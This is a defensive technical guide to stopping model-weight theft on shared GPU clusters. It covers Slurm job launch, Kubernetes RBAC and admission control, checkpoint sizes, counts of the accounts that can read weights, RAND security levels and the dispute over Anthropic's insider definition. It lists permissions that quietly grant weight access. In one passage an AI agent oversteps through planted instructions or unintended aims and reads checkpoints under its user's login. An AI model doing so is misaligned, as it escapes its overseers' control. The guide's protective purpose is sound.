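# Access control on shared GPU training clusters under Kubernetes and Slurm

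## How a shared training cluster works and where the weights sit

A training cluster is a group of computers used to train and test machine-learning models. Each computer, or node, usually holds several GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. A fast network connects the nodes so that one program can run on hundreds of them at once. Many researchers normally share a cluster. They submit their programs to a scheduler, which finds free nodes and starts the programs there. The programs read and write files on storage that all the nodes share. Some of those files hold weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model elsewhere.

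Access control on a shared training cluster has to let people run programs on a model while preventing some of them, or anyone who has taken over their accounts, from copying the model off the cluster. This is difficult because a program that trains a model has to read its weights. Whether permission to run a job also lets someone take the weights, and how to prevent that, depends largely on which component checks what, and when.

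An organisation could avoid part of the problem by giving each project its own machines, but GPUs are expensive and idle ones waste money. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two shared clusters at Meta with 24,000 GPUs between them. Researchers submitted about 7,200 jobs a day to one and 4,400 to the other, and the clusters ran at 83% and 85% utilization. Jobs on 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of the total and used 12% of the GPU resources, so most of the load came from smaller jobs. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes a small Austrian cluster that accepts lower peak utilization to give its users prioritized access.

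### The parts of a cluster

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a reference design for large shared computers that has four zones. A companion from NIST (2026) adapts 60 security controls to such systems.

The access zone contains the login nodes, which users connect to from outside to prepare files and submit jobs. A job is a program, often spread over many nodes, that a user asks the cluster to run. The management zone contains the scheduler and the services that configure everything else, and ordinary users don't need direct access to it. Jobs run in the compute zone. In Meta's clusters, each compute node has eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The node is connected to an Ethernet network for scheduling and storage traffic, and to a faster InfiniBand network that GPUs use to exchange results during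 training.

The storage zone holds the data and the saved models. Meta's researchers have a shared filesystem for home directories and everyday checkpoints, a read-only cache for datasets, and an object store for checkpoints that the filesystem cannot handle. Guo and colleagues point out that on most such systems, the operating system of the node that mounts a filesystem enforces access to the files. The storage servers largely accept the user identity that the node reports, so a rogue machine that mounts the filesystem controls all the data on it.

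### Users, root and containers

Linux identifies each user by a number, the UID, and each group by another, the GID. Every running program carries a UID, and every file has an owner, a group and a set of permissions. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks the program's UID against the file's owner, group and permissions. On a cluster, each user and group must have the same number on every machine, and SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* lists this as the first setup step. If UID 5136 belongs to one person on the login node and another on a compute node, the second person can read the first one's files.

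Root is the user with UID 0, and these permissions do not restrict it. A program running as root can normally read any file on the node's own disks and the memory of other programs on that node. It can also start a program under any other UID. This makes root dangerous to shared storage, because the filesystem cannot distinguish a request made by user 5136 from one made by root under that UID. How much access root on one node has to other nodes depends on the configuration.

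A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, and a container runtime such as Docker starts it in a partly isolated space. The Linux kernel provides the isolation. Namespaces give the program its own view of files, processes and the network, control groups cap its memory and processor time, and a filter called seccomp limits the system calls it can make. But unlike a virtual machine, a container shares the kernel with everything else on the node, and code that gets past the isolation escapes onto the node itself.

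Who starts the container also matters. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues run their users' containers with Enroot, a runtime that works entirely under the calling user's UID. They rejected Docker for that purpose because its background service runs as root, which made access to it "equivalent to root on the node".

### One job under Slurm

Slurm is the scheduler common on research supercomputers. It runs jobs as ordinary Linux users. Suppose a researcher wants to go on training a model from yesterday's checkpoint. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, from the company that maintains Slurm, describes most of what happens after she logs in:

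1. The login node checks her key or password, often with a second factor, and gives her a session under her own UID.
2. She submits a script with the command `sbatch`. The request goes to Slurm's controller, `slurmctld`, along with her UID and GID. An authentication service, by default one called MUNGE, vouches for the sender using a secret key that every node holds.
3. The controller passes the request through any plugins the site has installed, which can change it. It then checks that she may use the partition she asked for (a named set of nodes with its own rules on who may use it) and that the job fits her limits. If so, it picks nodes or puts the job in the queue.
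4. When the script launches its parallel work, the controller issues a signed credential that names the resources. The daemon on each compute node, `slurmd`, takes part in the launch only after a check of that signature. It runs as root, since it has to start programs for every user.
5. A helper process, `slurmstepd`, switches from root to the researcher's UID and only then starts her program.
6. The program opens the checkpoint. The kernel on the compute node decides whether it may, by her UID and groups. Slurm has no part in this.
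7. The program saves new checkpoints as it goes, and they belong to her UID.

Slurm's standard checks cover nodes, time and quotas, but not which files a job will open. Slurm does not deliver those files to the node. According to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*, they must already be on a shared filesystem or the node's local disk. In this basic setup, a researcher whose job can read a checkpoint can also read it herself. Linux applies the same permission check to her training program as to `cp`, which she could use to copy the checkpoint into her home directory. If the login node mounts the same storage, she can do this without running a job.

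SchedMD warns against letting people submit jobs from workstations where they have root, because they could read the secret key in step 2 and run jobs as root on the cluster.

### The same job under Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines. Users submit work through a single programming interface, the API server, rather than by logging in to a node. They send it a request to create a pod, which is one or more containers placed together on a node. The request specifies the container image to run, the number of GPUs and the storage to attach. A large training job is a set of pods, usually one per node.

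According to the Kubernetes documentation, the API server puts each request through a series of checks. Authentication identifies the requester by name, for example from a certificate or token. Kubernetes keeps no list of human users and relies on whatever system issued the credential. Authorization then determines whether that requester may perform the requested action on that kind of object in a given namespace, a named division of the cluster to which an administrator can limit permissions. For this, most clusters use role-based access control (RBAC), which groups permissions into roles and assigns the roles to users or programs. If a cluster has several authorization modules, a request needs approval from only one of them.

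Admission control is the first step that examines what is inside the pod, including the requested image, storage and UID. It can alter or refuse the request, and a single refusal at this stage is final. It applies to requests that create, change, delete or connect to an object, but not to requests that only read one.

The API server then stores the pod's description in a database called etcd. According to the Kubernetes components overview, a scheduler picks the node, and the kubelet, an agent on that node, makes sure the container runtime starts the containers.

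A pod runs under a service account, an identity for programs, rather than under the researcher's own identity. If she doesn't name one, the pod gets its namespace's default account. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* describes how the system then places a short-lived token for that account inside the pod, unless someone has switched this off. The token works with the API server and with any outside service set up to accept it, which may include an object store that holds checkpoints. When the program opens a file on an attached volume, the kernel still checks the UID, as before, and not the token. But the UID now comes from the pod's description or the container image, and it is often root.

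Slurm runs each job under the submitting user's UID, and file permissions then determine which weights the job can access. Under Kubernetes, a person who is allowed to create pods might also choose the pod's UID and storage, so much of the protection has to come earlier, when the API server accepts or rejects the pod.

### The size of a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, often together with the other data needed to resume training. Large runs need checkpoints because failures interrupt them often. NVIDIA cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, where unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. NVIDIA says checkpoints are usually saved every 15 to 30 minutes. MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, estimates that a cluster of 16,000 accelerators should save one every 9.3 minutes, and a cluster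 of 100,000 every 1.5 minutes.

The size follows from the number of parameters. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes for each parameter under the common recipe of mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The model computes with 16-bit weights. The optimizer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of them, plus two running averages per parameter that steer the next adjustment. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

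| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 560 GB |
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 980 GB |

Other figures are close to this. *LLMTailor* (2026) puts a checkpoint at at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which is the same ratio. MLCommons gives 912 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, which matches 980 GB if its gigabytes are binary (2^30 bytes). NVIDIA's figure is 782 binary gigabytes, about 840 GB, because it includes the gradients (the corrections computed at each step) and leaves out the master copy. The total in memory during training is higher because the gradients add two bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB for this model.

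A thief needs only 140 GB of the 980 GB, because running the model doesn't require the optimizer's averages, which are for resuming training. Rounding the weights to four bits each would reduce that to about 35 GB, with some loss of quality. Hiding only the 16-bit file would not help much, because anyone who can read the master copy can make the 16-bit weights from it. The size of the weights doesn't slow anyone down inside the cluster either. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues measured a 140 GB load at about 5 seconds from their shared storage and about 20 seconds from a compute node's own drives.

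### Where the weights are while a job runs

People tend to think of the checkpoint directory, but a running job leaves weights in several other places.

| Place | What is there | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Shared filesystem or object store | Complete checkpoints, often a long series of them | Until someone or some cleanup rule deletes them |
| Long-term and archive storage | Finished models and selected checkpoints | Years, or decades in an archive |
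| Local drives and burst buffers (fast storage between the nodes and the filesystem) | Checkpoints on their way in or out, and copies made for speed | Until cleanup, which may not come with the end of the job |
| Host memory, the node's ordinary RAM | Weights being loaded or saved, and recently read files | Until the system reuses the memory |
| Another node's memory | Spare copies for quick recovery | Until newer copies replace them |
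| GPU memory | The weights in use | While the program runs, or longer if nothing clears the memory |

An administrator who has locked down the checkpoint directory may not know that a training job can also keep spare copies in the memory of its own node and of a peer node. Han and colleagues describe an earlier system called Gemini (unrelated to Google's models) that keeps snapshots in both places so that a job can recover without reading from slow storage. Their own system, TierCheck, sends compressed updates to both places every few steps and moves full checkpoints to remote storage in the background.

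Large models rarely fit in one node's memory. The 1,120 GB of training state above would fill 14 GPUs of 80 GB before any working data, so it needs at least two of Meta's nodes, and in practice usually many more. Each process saves its own piece, called a shard. In the MLCommons benchmark, 64 processes write the 912 GB checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model, and the eight processes on one node write 114 GB of it. An attacker who broke into that node could read the eighth of the model saved by its own processes, and could generally read every other shard from the shared filesystem. Some setups also keep a full copy of the weights on every node or small group of nodes, as plain data parallelism does when the model is small enough to fit.

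### Four actors to plan for

Four kinds of actor matter here. Each can present a valid UID or token, so a cluster that checks only the credential will treat them alike.

The first is a researcher who has a genuine account and the right to run jobs, but copies a model without permission for a side project or a future employer, or just to work on it at home. Prout, Reuther and colleagues, who run a supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, write in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) that worries about insiders have become more acute as more kinds of people share these machines.

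Someone with a stolen login can do whatever its owner can do until somebody notices. Prout and colleagues recall the May 2020 break-ins at research clusters, which forced centres in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom offline. Requiring a second factor at login makes a stolen password much less useful, but does little against someone who takes over an open session.

An attacker who plants hostile code in a dependency needs no login. Research software relies on a great deal of other people's code, and Guo and colleagues mention one data-mining package with 150 dependencies. All of that code runs inside the job, with the job's UID and any token the pod contains. Prout and colleagues doubt that training users to write safer software can solve this. Almost everyone on such a system writes code, but few are professional software developers, and much of what they run is a first draft or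 a large framework that they cannot vet. Prout and colleagues focus instead on separating users from one another.

The last is an AI agent, a program built on a language model that plans and carries out tasks by running commands. A researcher might have one edit training code, submit jobs overnight and read the results. If it works under her login, it can read every checkpoint she can, and the logs will record its actions under her name. It may overstep because it misunderstood the task, because someone planted instructions in a file it read, or because its training left it with aims nobody intended. It can also try many actions while she is asleep. An agent that uses a job's service account has that account's permissions instead, which may be narrower than hers, or much broader if several projects share the account.

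## Counting the accounts that can read a checkpoint

Anyone setting up or reviewing access control for a checkpoint should first find out which accounts can already read it. This depends on the file's permissions, but also on the scheduler, the storage servers, the backup system and any cloud service that holds a copy, and different people often manage each of these. An account is an effective reader if its existing rights let it obtain the checkpoint's contents, whether or not anyone intended that. It makes sense to count accounts before people, since thieves and AI agents can use accounts too.

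### The routes to one checkpoint

The work starts with a single checkpoint. An administrator lists every route to its contents, then the accounts that hold each route.

| Route | What opens it | Accounts that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| File permission | The owner, group and access list on the file and its directories | People who left the project but not its group |
| Starting a job that mounts the files | In Kubernetes, the right to create pods in a namespace that can mount the storage | Service accounts of tools that launch jobs |
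| Opening a shell in a running job | In Kubernetes, the `pods/exec` permission; under Slurm, the job owner's login or root | Support staff with debugging rights |
| Cluster administration | Root on the nodes, or a role that covers the whole cluster | Automation that configures the nodes |
| Storage administration | Root on the file servers, or control of the object store | A vendor's support login |
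| Backups | Read access to backups, snapshots or archives | Backup operators |
| Cloud keys | Any key or token that the object store accepts | Everyone who can read the place where the key is |

Under Slurm, permission to submit jobs gives a user access to few files she couldn't already read, because her jobs run under her own UID. Permission to create pods under Kubernetes can give her access to many more. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, a user who can create pods in a namespace implicitly has access to the storage those pods can mount, the namespace's Secrets (the objects that hold passwords and keys), and the rights of every service account in it. A researcher with this permission who is outside the group that owns a checkpoint could therefore start a pod that mounts the project's volume, give it the owner's UID, and read the files, unless an admission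 rule or the storage system stops her. Kubernetes advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak.

Some other permissions give more than their names suggest:

- `list` or `watch` on Secrets reveals their contents, just as `get` does. If one of them holds an object-store key, the holder has the key.
- `get` on `nodes/proxy` looks read-only, but it lets the holder run commands in every pod on the node. Those commands bypass both admission control and the audit log.
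- Permission to create persistent volumes lets the holder attach a node's own disk to a pod, along with whatever other containers keep there.
- `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` produces a working token for a service account, and `impersonate` lets the holder act as another user.
- Members of the group `system:masters` skip every RBAC check, and deleting their role bindings doesn't change that.

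Some accounts can read the checkpoint only through another account, so a single pass may not find them all. The administrator lists the accounts that can read the checkpoint directly, adds every account that can act as one already on the list or give itself the same rights, and repeats the second step until no new accounts appear. An account that can reach the checkpoint in several ways counts once.

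Each copy's readers need to be counted too. If 12 people can open the original and ten backup operators can restore last night's version, the checkpoint has 22 readers. Some copies may be outside the cluster. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers at AI developers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops.

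### A worked example

A hypothetical Kubernetes cluster has 150 researchers, 8 platform administrators who run the nodes and the API server, and 4 storage administrators. Each person has one account, and the example leaves out service accounts and outside backups. Project A wants 12 researchers to read its checkpoints, and the files belong to a group with exactly those 12 members. But 40 researchers, including the 12, can start pods in the namespace where the checkpoints can be mounted, and no rule restricts which UID those pods run as. The other 28 may have access because they once helped with an evaluation, or because two teams shared a namespace to save effort.

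| Accounts | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who should have access | 12 | 12 |
| Other researchers who can start pods in the namespace | 28 | 40 |
| Platform administrators | 8 | 48 |
| Storage administrators | 4 | 52 |
| All other researchers, if they can use one node-level flaw | 110 | 162 |

Fifty-two accounts can read the checkpoint without exploiting a flaw, more than four times the intended number. An auditor who checked only the file's group would report 12.

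The last row also counts people who would need an exploit to read the checkpoint. The remaining 110 researchers can start pods in their own namespaces but not in project A's. If one of them escapes a container and becomes root on a node where project A's jobs also run, she can read those jobs' memory and mounted files. If the shared filesystem accepts whatever UID a node reports, she may not need to share a node with them. Including these researchers brings the total to as many as 162 possible readers. The total would be lower if project A had its own nodes and the storage servers refused requests for its files from anywhere else.

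Reporting the two totals separately is useful because reducing them takes different work. An administrator can lower the total of 52 in an afternoon by changing roles, but the gap between 52 and 162 depends on how well the cluster isolates jobs and nodes. Moving the 28 extra researchers out of the namespace would leave 24 effective readers, half of them administrators, so trimming researchers' permissions can reduce the count only to a limited extent.

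A count of accounts can also understate how many people and agents can read the weights. If each of the 40 researchers runs an AI agent under her own login, the number of accounts stays at 52, but the number of readers rises to 92.

### Is running a job the same as reading the weights?

The 28 extra researchers are in the count because they can start pods. Their manager might object that they have permission to run evaluations, which isn't permission to copy the model. The argument against the manager goes like this:

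1. A job that trains or runs a model has the weights in readable form.
2. The person who submits the job chooses the code that runs in it.
3. That code can read whatever the job can read.
4. The person can get hold of what the code writes.

If all four conditions hold, anyone allowed to run their own code in a job that loads the weights can also read and copy them.

Encrypting a checkpoint doesn't hide the weights from the job that loads it, because the job also needs the key, or something that decrypts the file for it. Homomorphic encryption would let a computer calculate with weights that stay encrypted throughout. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considered this method in a paper on confidential inference, which means running a model without exposing it to the owner of the hardware. The company judged the method too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference needs,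 and concluded that the weights have to be fully decrypted. Confidential computing hardware can hide a job's memory from the machine's operator, but the job's own code still sees the weights. In the example, this hardware might remove some of the 12 administrators from the count, but it would not remove any of the 28 researchers.

Splitting the model over many nodes does little to stop a user from copying it, since the same user's code runs on every node and can save every shard. The user can't copy the weights this way if the job only sends requests to a separate service that loads them.

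Users choose the code they run on most research clusters, because writing code is part of their work. An organisation could instead let them run only a reviewed program and supply the data and settings, but the review would have to be strict. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect model weights, points out that a function that returns one weight by its position is enough, since a user can call it repeatedly until she has them all. Letting users supply their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's output during training, also makes extraction easy for an engineer. RAND adds that popular tools for debugging and interpretability research give full access to the weights. A rule against "arbitrary code" that exempts these tools therefore leaves the weights readable.

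The third claim is hard to avoid because file permissions don't distinguish training from copying. A thief can copy a checkpoint by calling the training program's own checkpoint-saving function with a different path.

A researcher needs to retrieve at least her results, and on an ordinary cluster a job can write files of any size to storage that she can open from the login node. This access affects whether she can take the weights, not whether her code can read them. If the job could return very little data, she could not take them. RAND accepts arbitrary code under such a limit, and suggests limiting total output to, for example, less than 1% of the weights' size per year.

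So the manager is wrong about a cluster set up in the usual way. He would be right if he restricted the code or the output, or kept the weights in a separate service, but a written policy against copying would not be enough.

### What RAND recommends on copies and people

RAND based its study largely on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies. The study defines five security levels, each meant to protect against a stronger class of attacker than the last. Level 2 covers professional but opportunistic attackers and excludes insiders. Level 3 adds insiders and organised cybercrime, so it is the first level that covers a dishonest researcher.

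At level 2, weights may be stored on servers but not on laptops. The organisation must either prevent copies that break its rules or search the network for them regularly. Level 3 restricts weights to a small number of centrally managed locations. There can be separate copies for training, research and production, but each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The reasoning is that a less secure copy makes the protection of the others useless. On a training cluster, "number of copies" has to mean locations rather than files, because a large run may save a checkpoint every few minutes.

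Level 3 also caps the number of people with each kind of access:

| Kind of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running arbitrary code on the weights, with limited output | 100 |
| Working with the weights directly on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

The cap of 50 readers applies only to an isolated network with its external connections disabled and checks on devices that enter or leave the room, so it doesn't cover the cluster in the example. On an ordinary networked cluster, level 3 doesn't give even authorised users direct read access. All 52 accounts in the example therefore have access that level 3 doesn't allow, and all of them can make copies, for which the limit is 20.

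Level 3 creates another problem for shared clusters, because RAND doesn't want machines that store weights to also run less secure applications. An organisation could reserve some nodes for sensitive models, but it would lose some of the high utilization that made sharing attractive.

The caps come from expert judgement, and RAND offers its levels as rough calibration rather than a standard. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks tighter interfaces can ease much of this conflict, since more people can work with a model if fewer of them can copy it. Even so, RAND listed centralising copies and reducing the number of authorised people among its urgent priorities, and wrote in 2024 that leading AI companies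 had not fully implemented them.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques behind a model rather than its weights. Its framework adds to the 2024 levels without changing them. The central idea is to divide sensitive work into compartments, each with its own list of authorised people. At the framework's level 3, administrators get elevated rights only when they need them. At level 4, the operating system or the layer beneath it separates compartments, so that even a privileged user in one can't read files or attach a debugger in another. If a cluster did the same for weights, the eight platform administrators could no longer all read every project's checkpoints by default, and an intruder with root in another project's compartment would find it much harder to reach project A.

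RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities built to protect trained models from the most capable states. They have fixed software, restricted physical access and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The argument above assumes that users can choose what code they run, which fixed software prevents. But these facilities are for running finished models, and researchers who change their training code every day could hardly work with fixed software.

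### The dispute over who counts as having access

A November 2025 dispute about Anthropic showed how much such a count depends on the definition. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, the company promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders. It defined these as insiders who had access, or could request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights".

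Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably breaking this promise. Anthropic's models run in many data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A senior executive at one of those companies could give an in-house espionage team almost unlimited physical access to machines with the weights on them, and Habryka thought a competent team could extract them. He took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, so in his view the exclusion didn't apply to the cloud companies. He estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic's practice didn't match its written commitment, though he did not think the practice itself especially reckless.

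Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He read "insider" as anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, citing a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He considered this a natural category because such people are hard to defend against wherever they work, and because a company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

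The two readings produce very different counts. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that authorisation didn't matter, because the policy referred to access to the systems and a thief would act without permission. Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy was worded differently. He still guessed that someone who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to extract the weights.

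Habryka has the better case on the wording, as Karnofsky's concession suggests. Whether Anthropic was exposed depends on how hard it is to get from the machine to the weights, and neither side presented a test of that. A new version has since replaced the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe it as the most significant update so far.

The same ambiguity affects the illustrative cluster. Project A authorised 12 researchers. If any researcher's job can run on the nodes that process the weights, 162 accounts have access to those machines. That count leaves out the technicians who can open the racks but have no account. The 52 effective readers are the accounts whose existing rights are enough to get the weights.

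## Setting up Kubernetes namespaces, roles and pod rules

In the example cluster, 28 researchers could read project A's checkpoints only because they could start pods in its namespace. To prevent this, an administrator has to decide which namespace holds the project's storage, who may do what there, and what a pod there may contain. Kubernetes enforces these decisions at different points, and a rule applied at the wrong point has no effect.

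### What each check can see

Suppose one of the 28 asks the API server to create a pod in the namespace `project-a` that mounts the checkpoint volume and runs under the UID that owns the files. Authentication turns her certificate or token into a username and, with some login systems, a list of groups. If this fails, the server returns HTTP status 401. RBAC then checks whether any rule allows her username or groups to create pods in that namespace, and she gets a 403 if none does. RBAC can't check the volume or the UID because Kubernetes passes them only to admission control.

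Rules about a pod's UID or volumes have to be admission rules. Only roles control read access, so if a role lets a user fetch a Secret, no later check can stop them.

Some old clusters still load a policy file from an earlier system called ABAC. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, these policies often gave every service account full access to the API. Kubernetes allows a request if either ABAC or RBAC approves it, so carefully written RBAC roles do little to restrict access on such a cluster until somebody removes the old file.

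### Roles and bindings

A Role lists permissions within one namespace. A ClusterRole has no namespace of its own, so it can also cover cluster-wide resources, such as nodes. Neither has any effect until a binding assigns it to users, groups or service accounts.

| List of permissions | Kind of binding | Where the permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Role | RoleBinding | The namespace that contains both |
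| ClusterRole | RoleBinding | Only the binding's namespace |
| ClusterRole | ClusterRoleBinding | Every namespace, and objects outside namespaces |

A ClusterRole with a RoleBinding suits a cluster with many projects, because administrators can define "researcher" once and assign it separately in each project.

RBAC has no deny rules. An administrator can't grant a role to "all researchers except the evaluators", and giving an evaluator a narrow role doesn't limit a broader one she already has through a group. To revoke a permission, the administrator has to find every binding that grants it. Some bindings name groups from the organisation's login system, so anyone who can edit those groups can change access to the cluster without touching Kubernetes.

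On Google's managed Kubernetes service, the built-in group `system:authenticated` covers anyone signed in with a Google account, including Gmail users, not only the cluster's own users. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* therefore treats binding a role to that group as almost the same as binding it to the public.

Kubernetes comes with three ready-made roles for use inside a namespace. `view` allows reading most objects but not Secrets, because a Secret may contain a service account's credentials. `edit` allows reading Secrets and running pods under any service account in the namespace, which is easy to miss when choosing a role for researchers. `admin` adds the right to create roles and role bindings in the namespace. Kubernetes assembles these roles from smaller roles that carry a particular label, so installing a new training tool can give everyone with `edit` access to that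 tool's job type.

### One namespace for each project and sensitivity level

A researcher who can create pods in a namespace can also gain access to its Secrets. She names a Secret in the pod's description, and when the pod starts, the kubelet fetches it with its own credentials and puts it in the container. RBAC never checks whether she may read the Secret because she never requests it from the API server. The pod also gets any volumes and service-account tokens that its description names.

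RBAC can do little to restrict what a user's new pods mount. A rule can name specific objects in its `resourceNames` field, but this doesn't work for `create`, since the new object may not have a name yet when the server authorizes the request. Restricting a pod's name wouldn't restrict what it mounts anyway. Kubernetes once offered an annotation that limited which Secrets a service account's pods could mount, but according to its *Security* documentation, it deprecated the annotation in version 1.32 and now recommends separate namespaces. Because of these limits, Kubernetes calls boundaries within a namespace weak.

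Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can mount every volume in it, so a volume belongs there only if all of those people should be able to read it. The same rule applies to each Secret and service account.

Project A has checkpoints for 12 people. Suppose it also has evaluation data for 40, including those 12. If both are in one namespace, C can contain at most 12 people, and the other 28 have nowhere to run their evaluations. With two namespaces, `project-a-weights` and `project-a-eval`, C contains 12 people in the first and 40 in the second, and nobody has too much access. The project therefore needs a namespace for each sensitivity level, and a cluster with six such projects needs 12. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* gives similar advice, based on practice. It suggests splitting a namespace when a user has more permissions than she needs, and describes a separate namespace for every workload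 as common.

After the split, only the 12 researchers and the 12 administrators can in effect read the weights. The 28 evaluators can't mount the model's files, so they need another way to test it, such as a service that loads the weights for them.

A few things still cross the boundary:

- A claim belongs to a namespace, but the persistent volume behind it belongs to the whole cluster. An administrator who creates a second volume for `project-a-eval` that points to the same directory undoes the split.
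- A volume can outlive its claim and pass to another namespace with the data still on it. Kubernetes advises setting the reclaim policy to `Delete` on shared storage classes. This also means that deleting the claim can delete the checkpoints.
- A pod can name an NFS server and directory in its own description and mount them without any claim. The Baseline pod standard, described below, permits this, but Restricted doesn't.
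- By default, pods in different namespaces can connect to one another, and the traffic is unencrypted. Network policies can block such connections, but only if the cluster's network plugin supports them. Otherwise Kubernetes ignores the policies.

### A role for a researcher

This role lets a researcher submit jobs, follow them and read their output:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
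kind: ClusterRole
metadata:
  name: researcher
rules:
- apiGroups: ["batch"]
  resources: ["jobs"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch", "create", "delete"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

- `apiVersion` selects the RBAC part of the programming interface. `kind: ClusterRole` makes the list reusable, and `name` is what the bindings refer to.
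- The first rule covers Jobs, the Kubernetes objects that start pods and replace those that fail. `apiGroups` says which part of the interface the object belongs to. RBAC has no notion of who owns a Job, so `delete` applies to colleagues' Jobs as well.
- The second rule lets her see the pods that her Jobs have started. The empty quotation marks stand for the core group, which includes pods. She also sees the full description of every other pod in the namespace, so a password that somebody typed into one is visible to her.
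- The third rule covers logs, which RBAC treats separately from the pod itself.

A binding then gives the role to the evaluators, in one namespace only:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: researchers
  namespace: project-a-eval
subjects:
- kind: Group
  name: project-a-evaluators
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
roleRef:
  kind: ClusterRole
  name: researcher
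  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
```

The `subjects` lines name the group that receives the role, and `roleRef` names the role. Nobody can change `roleRef` once the binding exists. An administrator can therefore let a project lead who has the researcher role update this one binding. She can then add and remove people, but can't exchange the role for a stronger one.

The role does not let the researcher read Secrets directly, open shells or change permissions, but it does let her create Jobs, and a Job runs whatever pod she specifies. She can therefore use a Job to access the volumes and Secrets in `project-a-eval`, though not other namespaces or her colleagues' running containers. The checkpoints are protected from her only because they are in a separate namespace.

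Google Cloud recommends giving each workload its own service account and giving the default account no roles. It also recommends turning off automatic mounting of the service account token in pods that don't call the API server. A researcher who writes her own pod spec can turn mounting back on, so it is safer to give no service account in the namespace permissions that she shouldn't have.

Wildcards are risky in any role because an asterisk under `resources` or `verbs` covers every resource or verb that exists now and any that a later version or newly installed tool adds.

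### Rights that give more than they seem to

| Right | What its holder can do | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| `list` or `watch` on `secrets` | Read the contents of every Secret in range | Mount only the Secret that a job needs |
| `create` on `pods/exec` | Run commands in a running job, with its UID and its mounted files | Grant it for named pods, for a limited time |
| `create` on `persistentvolumes` | Attach a node's own disk to a pod | Let users create claims, and administrators volumes |
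| `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Run commands in every container on a node | Grant `nodes/metrics` and `nodes/stats` |
| `escalate` on roles | Write a role with rights the holder lacks | Reserve it for platform administrators |
| `bind` on roles | Assign a role with rights the holder lacks | List the roles that the holder may assign |
| `impersonate` | Act as another user, group or service account | List the identities, and limit the actions |
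| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Obtain a token for a service account | List the service accounts |
| `patch` on `namespaces` | Relabel a namespace to weaken its pod rules or open its network | Reserve it for platform administrators |
| Creating and approving certificate requests | Obtain a login certificate under any name | Keep the two rights apart |
| Control of admission webhooks | Read objects on their way into the cluster, and in some cases change them | Reserve it for platform administrators |

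The right to open a shell in a pod deserves particular care on a cluster that holds model weights, because `kubectl cp`, which copies files out of a pod, uses the same mechanism. A support engineer who can open a shell to debug project A's training job can also copy its checkpoint to a laptop.

For a time, even a read-only role with `get` on `pods/exec` could let a user run commands in a pod. The command that opens a shell used to begin with a POST request, which RBAC treats as `create`. Kubernetes then moved it to WebSockets, whose connections must begin with a GET request, which RBAC treats as `get`. Kubernetes' *KEP-4006* describes the fix. Since version 1.35, the API server also checks for `create` by default, and Kubernetes plans to remove the option to turn this check off in version 1.38.

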